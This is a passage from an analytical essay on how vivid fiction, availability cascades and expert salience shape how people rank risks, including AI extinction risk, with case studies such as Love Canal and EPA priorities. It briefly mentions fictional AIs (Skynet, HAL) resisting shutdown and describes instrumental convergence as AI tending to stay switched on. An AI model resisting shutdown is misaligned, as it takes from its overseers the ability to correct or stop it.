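In a British survey reported in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), 25 per cent of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Someone who expects an army of robots may feel safe because they see none, or assume that a human army could defeat them. That person could be quite frightened of AI and still see no point in testing a program that only produces text.

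Vivid images from fiction can also misdirect spending. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who criticised the US government for guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism instead of strengthening emergency services that would help in any disaster. A government would make the same mistake if it banned humanoid soldiers but did nothing about AI-designed viruses.

The films are less misleading than the images people remember from them. Skynet, the military computer system in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war after its operators try to shut it down. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Both systems resist shutdown, a behavior on Axios' list that the metal skeleton on the *Terminator* posters doesn't convey.

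People have begun to draw on experience of real AI as well as these images. Vicsek and Pinter held half their interviews before the release of ChatGPT and half from late 2024. The students interviewed later relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. This change may have made their view of today's AI more accurate. But experience with chatbots isn't necessarily a better guide than films to how people might lose control of a much more powerful system.

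### Who might be overrating the risk?

The evidence is mostly against the idea that films alone have given the general public an exaggerated fear of AI, and the timing doesn't fit it well either. *The Terminator* had been out for 38 years by December 2022, when only 7 per cent of the Americans in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey named AI as a possible cause of extinction. By August 2026 the figure was 34 per cent. In between, AI improved enormously and its developers began to issue warnings, whereas the amount of fiction about killer robots did not grow fivefold.

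Films may still have made those warnings more effective. In September 2026, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues said in *Cineplexity*, an NPR discussion of killer AI in the cinema, that the old stories felt more real than ever. Bingaman and colleagues' result also fits this, since the film villains had an effect only when combined with text. If so, fiction and evidence have raised concern together, and a poll can't show how much each contributed.

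People who have heard little of the argument for AI risk beyond the films seem at least as likely to dismiss the risk as to exaggerate it. The most direct evidence is Vicsek and Pinter's interviews, though 60 students in one city can't represent everyone. It is harder to tell whether devoted science fiction fans dismiss or exaggerate the risk, because they were more opposed than other people to autonomous weapons but more enthusiastic about AI.

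The conjunction fallacy is most concerning among readers who follow the subject closely enough to finish a scenario like *AI 2027*. They may give too much weight to one sequence of events or one date, even if their estimate for all routes to the same outcome combined is reasonable. They are also best placed to correct the mistake, because they can ask what probability the scenario gives each step and whether the other routes depend on the same steps.

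## Do policy makers and experts rank risks by what is vivid?

Governments can act on the public's view of a danger even if no official shares it, because politicians need votes and officials must carry out the laws politicians pass. Some of the best-documented examples come from chemical scares in the United States.

### How a scare becomes a law

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes two ways a belief can spread without new evidence. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, to win approval or avoid blame. An availability cascade combines the two, usually after a striking event, and the danger seems more plausible the more people talk about it.

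Their main case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, then covered it with soil and sold the land to the local school board for a dollar. A school and about 200 houses were later built there. In 1976, after several years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began reporting black sludge, foul smells and children with burns. In early 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found low levels of carcinogens in basements but didn't consider them threatening.

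That June the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, and she went door to door organising protests. Residents who missed the meetings heard about them from neighbours. The health department handed out test results without explaining them, so residents could not understand the figures. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily. Gibbs asked what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt these groups.

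By then, sounding calm had become politically damaging. The governor was in a close race for re-election, and residents were calling him a murderer. He agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists who re-examined the evidence began to say that people had exaggerated the danger, but anyone who said so in public risked being accused of a cover-up.

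In May 1980 a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents made the front page of *The New York Times*. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later rejected it. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years for cleaning up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

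Kuran and Sunstein argue that the publicity about Love Canal got a law passed that the EPA had already begun drafting, and that the money would have saved more lives elsewhere. Poor diet and lack of exercise were killing about 300,000 Americans a year but got almost no attention. They admit in a footnote that opening with stories like this exploits their readers' reliance on availability.

In their second case, the correction came after the public had already reacted. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would develop cancer by the age of six. The television programme *60 Minutes* showed a skull and crossbones on an apple in its report. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Apple sales had already collapsed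 when the EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, an estimate it later lowered to one in 250,000. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States in 1989.

Joining an informational cascade can be reasonable. Someone who can't test the soil may do well to take their neighbours' fear into account, but the neighbours may be frightened only because they noticed that somebody else was.

A cascade requires that some people's alarm frightens others. Fear can also rise suddenly without one. As Kuran and Sunstein point out, millions of people may each react independently to the same plane crash. If a serious AI accident pushed AI up the public's ranking overnight, that alone wouldn't show that a cascade had occurred.

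### When the scare has something behind it

Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved Love Canal a significant risk to anyone. Later research makes that claim harder to defend. Austin and colleagues matched women who had lived there to state birth records and found 1,767 single births between 1960 and 1996 (*Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York*, 2011). Before the families moved away, the women were more likely than other women in the state to give birth prematurely, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Boys born between 1983 and 1996 also had more birth defects than expected, but that result could have been chance.

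Other Superfund sites seem to have been harmful too. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) compared births to mothers living within two kilometres of a site with births to mothers living two to five kilometres away, before and after the clean-up. Living close to a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20 to 25 per cent higher risk of birth defects.

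The data on deaths are less alarming. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, followed 6,181 people and could not show that their overall death rate differed from the state's or the county's. However, Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, notes that the residents had more deaths from heart attacks and from causes such as suicide and road accidents. Many residents were still fairly young when the study ended, so it could have missed diseases that take decades to develop.

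So the residents were probably right that the site was dangerous, even though some of the studies that frightened them were bad. Kuran and Sunstein's complaint about priorities still partly holds, because a real danger can harm far fewer people than tobacco does. They also concede that such campaigns often do good by forcing a debate on problems people have long ignored, and they include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of availability cascades.

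Their theory can explain silence as well as panic. If officials hide their doubts when everyone else is afraid, they may also hide their fears when everyone else thinks those fears are ridiculous. An official who privately worried about AI in 2015 might have said nothing for fear of ridicule, which may also lead some people to leave AI off a list of extinction risks. Colleagues who heard nobody sensible mention AI would then have concluded that there was nothing to worry about. If so, part of the rise in official concern since then may have come from people who were already worried and no longer had to hide it.

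### The EPA compares its own priorities

In 1986 the head of the EPA asked its staff to work out which environmental problems were most dangerous. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes how about 75 managers and specialists spent nine months comparing 31 problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to nature, and damage to things people value, such as buildings and clear views. They considered the risk that remained under existing controls.

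EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) compared the results with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986. The table lists some of the largest differences, and its last column gives Morgenstern's comparison of risk and agency effort.

| Problem | EPA specialists | Public's rank, out of 15 | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | 1 | High |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6 | Low |
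| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 | Low |
| Global warming | High for nature and property, low for health | 15 | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were, overall, closer to public opinion than to its own specialists' estimates. The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a group of outside scientists, later came to the same conclusion about the agency's funding, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

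The match with public opinion doesn't prove that officials were following it. Some problems may have looked small because the agency had already spent so much controlling them. Morgenstern thought this likely for water pollution from factories and towns, but not for hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even without a long history of spending. The agency also had no clear legal authority over indoor air, and consumer products were mainly another agency's job.

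Much of the public's influence on the EPA came through Congress. The agency had to administer nine major laws, many with deadlines, and it couldn't excuse a missed deadline by saying it had been working on something more important. It also couldn't satisfy a homeowner beside a waste dump by saying that other dumps were worse.

Morgenstern also describes an obstacle to new programmes that is unrelated to fear. An established programme has staff who defend it and years of measurements to justify its budget, while someone proposing a programme for a new problem has neither. An agency can therefore neglect a new danger for lack of data, even if its staff can easily picture the danger. This would put AI at a disadvantage against pandemics, for which there are already laboratories, hospital records and whole departments.

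The public's concern about waste reflected more than confusion. In the polls, 76 per cent called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 per cent thought any waste was close enough to threaten their own health. Frederick Allen, an EPA official who helped with the comparison, wrote in EPA Journal that people disliked waste dumps partly because nobody had asked their permission and there was an obvious culprit. The EPA's specialists had deliberately left such considerations out, so they and the public were judging somewhat different things.

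Global warming is the closest of these cases to AI. Allen thought it came last because its consequences were far in the future and hard to imagine, since they went beyond ordinary experience. It also had many causes and no single culprit, and few people had heard much about it. Allen predicted that people would rank it higher once they knew more, and by 2022 it was second only to nuclear war among the causes of extinction that Britons chose. That history fits the idea that people neglect an unfamiliar danger until they hear about it often. It doesn't show that every unfamiliar danger should be ranked higher, because Allen's list also included genetic engineering, which both the specialists and the public ranked fairly low.

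### Why warnings don't lead to preparation

Even a government that accepts a warning may have little reason to prepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, so politicians who spent money where it won votes were wasting a great deal of it.

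Availability is an obvious explanation, since people can see a relief lorry arrive but can't see a flood that a better drain prevented. The $15 figure applies to hazards such as storms and floods, which recur often enough for researchers to measure the savings. Nobody could calculate such a figure for AI, and a voter who doesn't reward preparation for it might simply doubt that the preparation would work.

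Warnings might fail even if everybody reasoned perfectly. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain why forecasts of exceptional or rare events seldom lead to an adequate response. In the model, nobody has trouble imagining the danger, but people ignore the expert because they can predict what the expert would say. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026) develops the model with climate change as the main example.

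In a simplified version, 100 countries each decide how much to pollute, and each extra unit of pollution costs every country either $1 or $3. The countries think the two are equally likely, and only the expert knows which is true. Each country considers only its own losses, so it stops polluting when another unit would bring in less than the $2 it expects to lose. The expert counts the losses of all 100 countries, and so wants each country to act as if a unit cost it $100 or $300, depending on which figure is true.

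If the true cost is $1 and the expert says so, the countries will pollute more, because they had been allowing for $2. If the expert says $3 and they believe it, they will pollute less, which is closer to what the expert wants. So the expert would say $3 whatever the true cost was. The countries can work this out, so they ignore the warning and keep allowing for $2, even when the warning is true.

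Let *c* be the cost of one more unit of pollution to each of *n* countries. A country pollutes until the benefit of another unit falls to its own estimate of *c*, but the expert wants it to stop at *n* × *c*. With one country, the two agree and the expert has no reason to exaggerate. As *n* grows, their preferred stopping points move further apart.

Uncertainty can make the expert more believable. If the cost might be either $1 or $1,000 and is really $1, a false warning of $1,000 would make countries cut back much further than even the expert wants, so the expert has a reason to be honest. Colo and Pommey find that warnings are most likely to fail when there are many contributors, each suffers little from the damage, and the uncertainty is small.

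This pattern fits climate change better than AI. Only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems, their staff would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and estimates of the danger vary enormously. In the model, these conditions should make an honest warning easier to believe. People might still not believe it if they thought the person giving it wanted something other than the public good, such as a higher share price.

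The model is a possible explanation, not evidence of what people do. But it shows that people who fail to act on a forecast haven't necessarily failed to imagine the disaster. They may have pictured it clearly and decided that the expert would have described it that way regardless.

### Presidents at the cinema

A danger can also come to a president's attention without pressure from voters. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager hacks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar, Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked the country's senior general whether it could really happen. The general looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

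In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The directive is a matter of record, but the story of the meeting comes from people's recollections. If they are accurate, the film prompted the question and the general's staff answered it, which is different from a film persuading a president that it is realistic. Reagan might have ranked computer security higher for a good reason, the staff's answer, even though he came across it by accident.

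Reagan recorded his reaction to *The Day After* in his diary. He watched the film on 10 October 1983, more than a month before the public did, and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. The film evidently affected his mood, but he had held that view of deterrence for years.

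People often also credit the film with the nuclear missile treaty that Reagan signed with the Soviet Union in 1987. Some say Reagan sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying that it had played a part, but Meyer has called the telegram a myth. Reagan also attended a Pentagon briefing on the real plans for nuclear war in the weeks after he saw the film, so any change of heart he had that autumn could have come from the briefing instead.

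The evidence that a film may have added to Joe Biden's worries about AI comes from one aide. Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

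The film can't have started the policy, because it opened in July 2023 and the White House had already called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how AI could clone a voice, which were demonstrations of things AI could already do. The anecdote became famous partly because it is a good story, which is a reason to be careful about how much weight to give it.

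### How official lists deal with AI

Governments also rank dangers more formally. Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a secret assessment of emergencies that could hit the country. For each emergency, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones, and score it for likelihood and impact.

In the January 2025 edition, a pandemic had a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening within five years, and its impact was in the top category, catastrophic. The nuclear entries included a reactor accident and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. AI had no emergency scenario of its own. The 2023 edition had mentioned it among chronic risks, meaning long-term problems that gradually weaken a country, and in 2025 the government moved these into a separate analysis.

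AI is hard to rank against a pandemic because officials score a pandemic as a single event but describe AI as a condition that makes many events more likely. As in the public's rankings, they would presumably count an AI-designed virus as a pandemic or an attack.

The method also excludes extinction, because a reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely versions of a hazard, however bad they would be. A danger like the invented Hazard C, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, would be left out. But the rule excludes extinction by nuclear war or disease as well as by AI, so it isn't biased against AI in particular.

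AI is at a disadvantage at an earlier step, when officials decide which risks are plausible. For a pandemic, they can start from influenza or covid and ask what would happen if the next virus were deadlier. For AI, they have no earlier catastrophe to scale up, so they must judge whether a chain of events makes sense. Officials who judged by how easily a scenario comes to mind might dismiss a loss of control because it is hard to picture, or accept a cyberattack because it is easy to picture, and readers could not tell from the finished register which had happened.

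In the United States, by contrast, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which RAND published in 2024, covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and treats AI partly as something that could make the other catastrophes worse. Because Congress had asked about catastrophes from the start, nobody had to show that an AI disaster was a reasonable worst case before including it. AI's place on an official list can therefore depend on what lawmakers ask for, regardless of how vivid the risk seems to the people who write the list.

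### Are experts exempt?

Specialists know more than the public about the hazards they study, and nuclear specialists rate nuclear power as far less risky than the public does. But specialists also have to guess when they lack evidence. The EPA's specialists had good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and almost nothing on hundreds or thousands of others. Morgenstern says they had to judge whether the 30 accounted for only a small part of the risk or whether earlier researchers had studied the worst pollutants first. Some observers thought the EPA paid too little attention to damage to nature because it had become so good at calculating cancer risks.

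So experts may favour risks that have been measured, much as the public favours those it has seen on film. Relying on measurements is closer to good practice, since they are evidence, which films usually aren't. But it can still lead experts to rank a danger lower just because nobody has found a way to measure it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent attempt to get experts to rank dangers from AI, a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. For risks within their expertise, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Each specialist also chose the three of the 24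 risks that concerned them most.

The rankings for concern and severity only partly overlapped. Cyberattacks and weapons came first for concern, chosen by 27 per cent, and tied for first in severity with two other risks. One of these, competition between developers, was outside the top five for concern. The largest gap that Saeri and colleagues single out is for overreliance, where people trust or depend on AI too much, which ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

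Saeri and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may reflect "salience effects", with specialists worrying about whatever stood out to them in areas they didn't know well. Overreliance would fit that explanation, because anyone who works with AI can think of a colleague who pastes in a chatbot's answer without checking it. The researchers also suggest that the specialists may have cared about things the severity scale didn't capture. Different groups of people answered the two questions, so the study can't show that any individual expert was inconsistent.

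The exact order for severity deserves little weight because the first and fifth risks were only 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues add that people may find it easier to imagine a catastrophe from weapons than from gradual social change, so salience may have affected the severity ratings too.

These results also cannot show whether AI ranks above or below nuclear war, because the specialists compared AI risks only with one another. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy, so a very expensive cyberattack would count even if nobody died.

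The participants may also have been unusually worried. A fifth of the 826 specialists whose invitations the team could track completed the survey, and they answered about risks they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity should weaken a reputational cascade, because nobody can lose face by disagreeing. But it doesn't prevent an informational cascade, because an unsure expert may still move towards the group if the others seem to know something, even though the others may have been just as unsure. The written reasons help, since they give experts more to consider than the numbers.

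### Knowing the argument or just hearing it often

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a link between experts' concern and their familiarity with safety research, based on a survey of 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers. Respondents said how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew that term well or fairly well.

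People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The gap was wider on a more specific question, whether people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought so, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

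Familiarity could produce these results in two ways. People who learn why a capable system might resist being switched off have a reason to change their minds. But people who hear the same worry at every conference may find it plausible because it is easy to recall, even if no one has given them a better argument. The survey asked people how well they knew the terms but didn't test their understanding, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

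Some of them may also have been worried before they read any of the research. About 9 per cent of the participants worked on AI safety, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The AI safety workers knew the terms better than the other participants and were much less likely to think that people had overstated the risks. Even a group this small could account for part of a correlation as weak as −0.23.

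The survey included a small test of vividness. Participants read one of four texts, including a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a calmer argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Their views moved only slightly, and by similar amounts whichever text they read. This is some evidence that vivid stories don't easily sway experts. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it would probably have missed a modest effect.

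A better test would ask experts to explain the argument for AI risk and the main objections to it, and also record how often they hear it discussed. If understanding drives concern, then among experts who hear the argument equally often, concern should rise with the quality of their explanations. If repetition drives it, experts who hear the argument constantly should be more worried than those who understand it just as well but work where it seldom comes up.

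## Does a biased source make a ranking wrong?

Even if researchers found that experts worry about AI mainly because they hear about it often, that wouldn't show that the experts worry too much, because a danger can be discussed often and still be real.

A biased process can give a right answer. A child who fears cobras because of a cartoon is right to think them more dangerous than hedgehogs. In arguments about the ranking of AI, people often show that vivid images, or a lack of them, influenced a ranking and infer that it is wrong, but the influence alone doesn't establish that.

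The critic still has to show that people would have felt much the same whichever hazard was greater, and that they have no better reason for their ranking. That would show only that the ranking is unsupported. To show that it is wrong, the critic needs evidence about the hazards.

Yudkowsky advises anyone who suspects a psychological error to first address the factual errors it caused: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" Estimating the chance of an asteroid strike takes astronomy and the historical record, even if a reviewer calls a novel about one apocalyptic or naive.

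### What a biased feeling is worth

A feeling is evidence of a danger if people would be less likely to have it when the danger is small. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether hazard A is greater than hazard B, and notices that A feels worse. How much this should change their mind depends on how likely A would be to feel worse if it were the greater hazard, and how likely if it weren't.

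Suppose risk A feels worse than risk B in 80 per cent of the comparisons where A is greater, and in 70 per cent of those where it isn't. If A is greater in 100 of 200 comparisons, it would feel worse in 80 of those and in 70 of the other 100. A would then feel worse in 150 comparisons and be greater in 80 of them, so knowing that A feels worse would raise the chance that it is greater only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

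The table adds two other cases.

| A feels worse if it is greater | A feels worse if it isn't | Chance that A is greater, if it feels worse | Chance that A is greater, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

If the percentages are 90 and 30, the feeling is good evidence, although it is still wrong fairly often. If both are 70 per cent, it is no evidence either way. Someone who discovers this about their feeling should go back to even odds, not conclude that B is greater. If other evidence had already made them 80 per cent sure that A was greater, they should go back to that.

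Weak evidence can add up when it comes from independent sources. If ten people independently had the feeling in the top row, their agreement would raise the chance to 79 per cent. But if all ten got it from the same film, their agreement would be little better evidence than one person's feeling. A poll in which millions of people dread a hazard may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

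A biased source can still rank things correctly. A bathroom scale that adds three kilos to everyone's weight still shows who is heavier, but one stuck at 70 kilos doesn't. Feelings about very large harms can be like the stuck scale. In one experiment Yudkowsky describes, people would accept an average tax rise of $80 to stop 2,000 birds a year from drowning in oil ponds. Other groups would accept $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. Someone guided by feelings this insensitive to numbers couldn't reliably rank a disaster that killed 100 million people below one that killed everybody.

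Nobody knows which row of the table describes people's feelings about AI.

### When memory is a good guide

Ease of recall is good evidence when an event is common and people hear about it roughly as often as it happens. Someone who has known six people with cancer and nobody struck by lightning will rank the two correctly.

Friedman, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. Their judgments of which risks killed more people correlated at 0.82 with actual deaths. Friedman suggests that people learn about such risks from their doctors and from what happens to those around them, and that the differences in death tolls are too large to miss. A person could wrongly believe that terrorists kill 10,000 Americans a year and still know that diabetes kills far more.

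Memory can't work like this for human extinction, because nobody would be left to remember it. Suppose the inhabitants of each of 1,000 safe planets have a 1 per cent chance of dying out over some long period, and those of each of 1,000 dangerous planets have a 90 per cent chance. At the end, about 990 safe planets and 100 dangerous ones will still be inhabited. None of the survivors will remember their own extinction, so they can't work out from memory which kind of planet they live on.

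Survivors might reason that most survivors live on safe planets, so they probably do too. Philosophers disagree about when that kind of reasoning is sound, but it relies on having survived, not on how easily one can recall a disaster.

People who rank causes of extinction by memory must therefore be recalling something else, such as smaller disasters or films.

### Past harm as evidence

Someone who wants to see a demonstrated harm before ranking AI beside nuclear war isn't just reacting to vivid images, because Hiroshima also proved that atomic bombs work. Some very good physicists had doubted this. Yudkowsky recounts that when Leo Szilard proposed building nuclear weapons with a chain reaction, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" because the possibility seemed remote. But anyone who had insisted on a demonstration would have ranked the atomic bomb too low until it exploded.

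The absence of past harm is evidence too, but its strength depends on how long the harm has been possible. Suppose a disaster would kill millions but leave plenty of people to record it, and its chance of happening each year is either 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent, with the two figures seeming equally likely. After 80 years without the disaster, there is a 91 per cent chance that the lower figure is right, compared with only 52 per cent after three years.

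Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, but AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves have existed for only a few. The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it applies only to systems that already exist.

Past harm is also a less reliable guide to much larger harms of the same kind. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo produced an explosion of 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight, because physicists had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's materials. They had nine years' experience of nuclear explosions by then, and their estimate was off by only a factor of two to four. The difference in scale between any past disaster and human extinction is far greater than that.

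A hazard that is more likely to cause a disaster can be less likely to cause extinction. Suppose a demonstrated hazard has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster this century, and such a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Its chance of causing extinction is 0.003 per cent. Suppose another hazard has never caused a disaster and has only a 1 per cent chance of doing so this century, but its disaster would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. Its chance of causing extinction is 0.01 per cent, more than three times as high.

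Past disasters can help people estimate the 30 per cent, but help little with the 1 in 10,000. So the record of past harm is a much better reason to put nuclear war above AI in a ranking of causes of mass death than in a ranking of causes of extinction. Different invented figures could put the demonstrated hazard first.

### The same charge against both sides

A critic can say that films have swayed people who rank AI high, and that people who rank it low are unable to picture the danger. Both claims could be true without showing where AI should rank.

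Yudkowsky's early views show how good feelings about a technology can lower its place in a ranking of risks. He once worried about engineered viruses but felt no anxiety about AI, which seemed to promise the largest benefits. After he worked through the problems in more detail, his worries reversed, although the benefits he expected stayed much the same. A sceptic could reply that anyone who spends years thinking about AI catastrophes will find them easy to recall. To settle this, the sceptic and Yudkowsky would have to discuss the details that changed his mind.

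Knowing about biases can make people less fair to their opponents. Yudkowsky cites experiments in which the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students put more effort into criticising arguments they disagreed with, and their views became more extreme after they read a balanced set. Both effects were stronger in students who knew the most about politics, because they could think of more objections. Someone who has just learned about the availability heuristic has another objection to use, and may raise it only against opponents.

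People can guard against this by checking their own ranking for the bias they see in others' rankings. Someone who dismisses fear of AI because it comes from films should ask how much of their fear of nuclear war comes from pictures of mushroom clouds. Someone who thinks others neglect AI because no AI catastrophe comes to mind should ask whether they neglect supervolcanoes for the same reason.

Some accusations of bias are easier to check than others. A critic who blames the conjunction fallacy has to say which details make a scenario improbable, and both sides can then argue about those details, whereas only mentioning *The Terminator* doesn't identify a claim to check.

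### Should dread count for its own sake?

Some scholars think governments should take dread into account when they set priorities, even if it is poor evidence of how likely a disaster is. Sunstein debated this in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006 with Slovic, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and two colleagues.

The Cultural Cognition Project (2016), a research group associated with Sunstein's opponents, says his book *Laws of Fear* blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking. Sunstein wanted to give more power to expert agencies protected from political pressure, which would weigh costs against benefits.

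Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society. Someone who distrusts large corporations, for example, might find nuclear power more frightening for that reason. Kahan and colleagues argued that many of the fears Sunstein called irrational express people's values, so an agency that ignores those fears also ignores what kind of society people want.

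Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that this tendency results from the limits on human reasoning. People sometimes fear things that aren't very dangerous and neglect things that are, and both mistakes cause serious problems. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's view as faulty reasoning.

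Whether dread should count depends on what a ranking measures. If it orders hazards by how likely they are to kill everyone, the right order doesn't depend on anybody's values, and a belief isn't more likely to be true because it expresses them. Sunstein has the better argument about this kind of ranking. A ranking of hazards by what the government should do about them has to depend partly on values. Experts know more than the public about how many people a hazard might kill, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much unfairness or loss of control matters.

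Friedman's survey suggests that people can separate their factual beliefs from their values. Participants gave terrorism the third-highest priority of the 100 risks but ranked it only 51st for deaths, about level with bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They also ranked it second for unfairness to its victims, behind child abuse, and second for the government's duty to protect people, behind nuclear war. So the high priority they gave terrorism doesn't seem to come from a belief that it killed a great many people.

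Friedman adds that people may use such judgements to defend policies they support for other reasons. The survey is also a poor guide to how well people estimate unprecedented dangers, because it tested their knowledge against recorded deaths. But it casts doubt on the assumption, which campaigners often make, that voters would give a danger higher priority if they understood how much harm it could do. Friedman gives AI as one example of such a danger.

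If fear has already raised someone's estimate of a hazard's probability, giving dread extra weight counts it twice. That extra weight can be large. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, explain that Posner's *Catastrophe* valued each life at $28 million, partly to reflect the horror of extinction, which put the cost of losing 12 billion people at $336 quadrillion. His value per life was about 3.5 times the $8 million or so that the EPA was using when they wrote, but estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a much larger factor.

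### Do people want to avoid catastrophes as such?

One argument for giving weight to dread is that people would rather lose lives one at a time than all at once. To test this, researchers have to keep the expected number of deaths the same and vary only how many people die at once.

Rheinberger and Treich give the example of the American president and vice-president, who travel separately. Suppose every flight has a 1 per cent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. If the two leaders fly together, there is a 1 per cent chance that both die. If they fly separately, the chance that both die falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance that exactly one dies is 1.98 per cent. The expected number of leaders killed is 0.02 either way. Someone who is averse to catastrophe prefers separate planes. A family might reasonably prefer to fly together, so that nobody has to live without the others.

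Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies in which people made choices like this on behalf of others. Of the 19 results they list, 13 pointed towards accepting catastrophes, three towards avoiding them, and three were mixed. In one British study of 222 people, 20 per cent thought 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident, while 67 per cent thought they would be worse in separate accidents.

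Some of these results may not be about catastrophe. In one experiment, participants had to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders who might catch a fatal disease. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each person with a 10 per cent chance of dying, or give it all to half the islanders, leaving those 50 with a 5 per cent chance and the other 50 with 15 per cent. The expected number of deaths was ten in both cases, yet 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

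Rheinberger and Treich classify equal doses as the more catastrophic option because the possible death tolls are more spread out. But the difference is tiny (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths rather than 2.96), so the participants were surely thinking about fairness.

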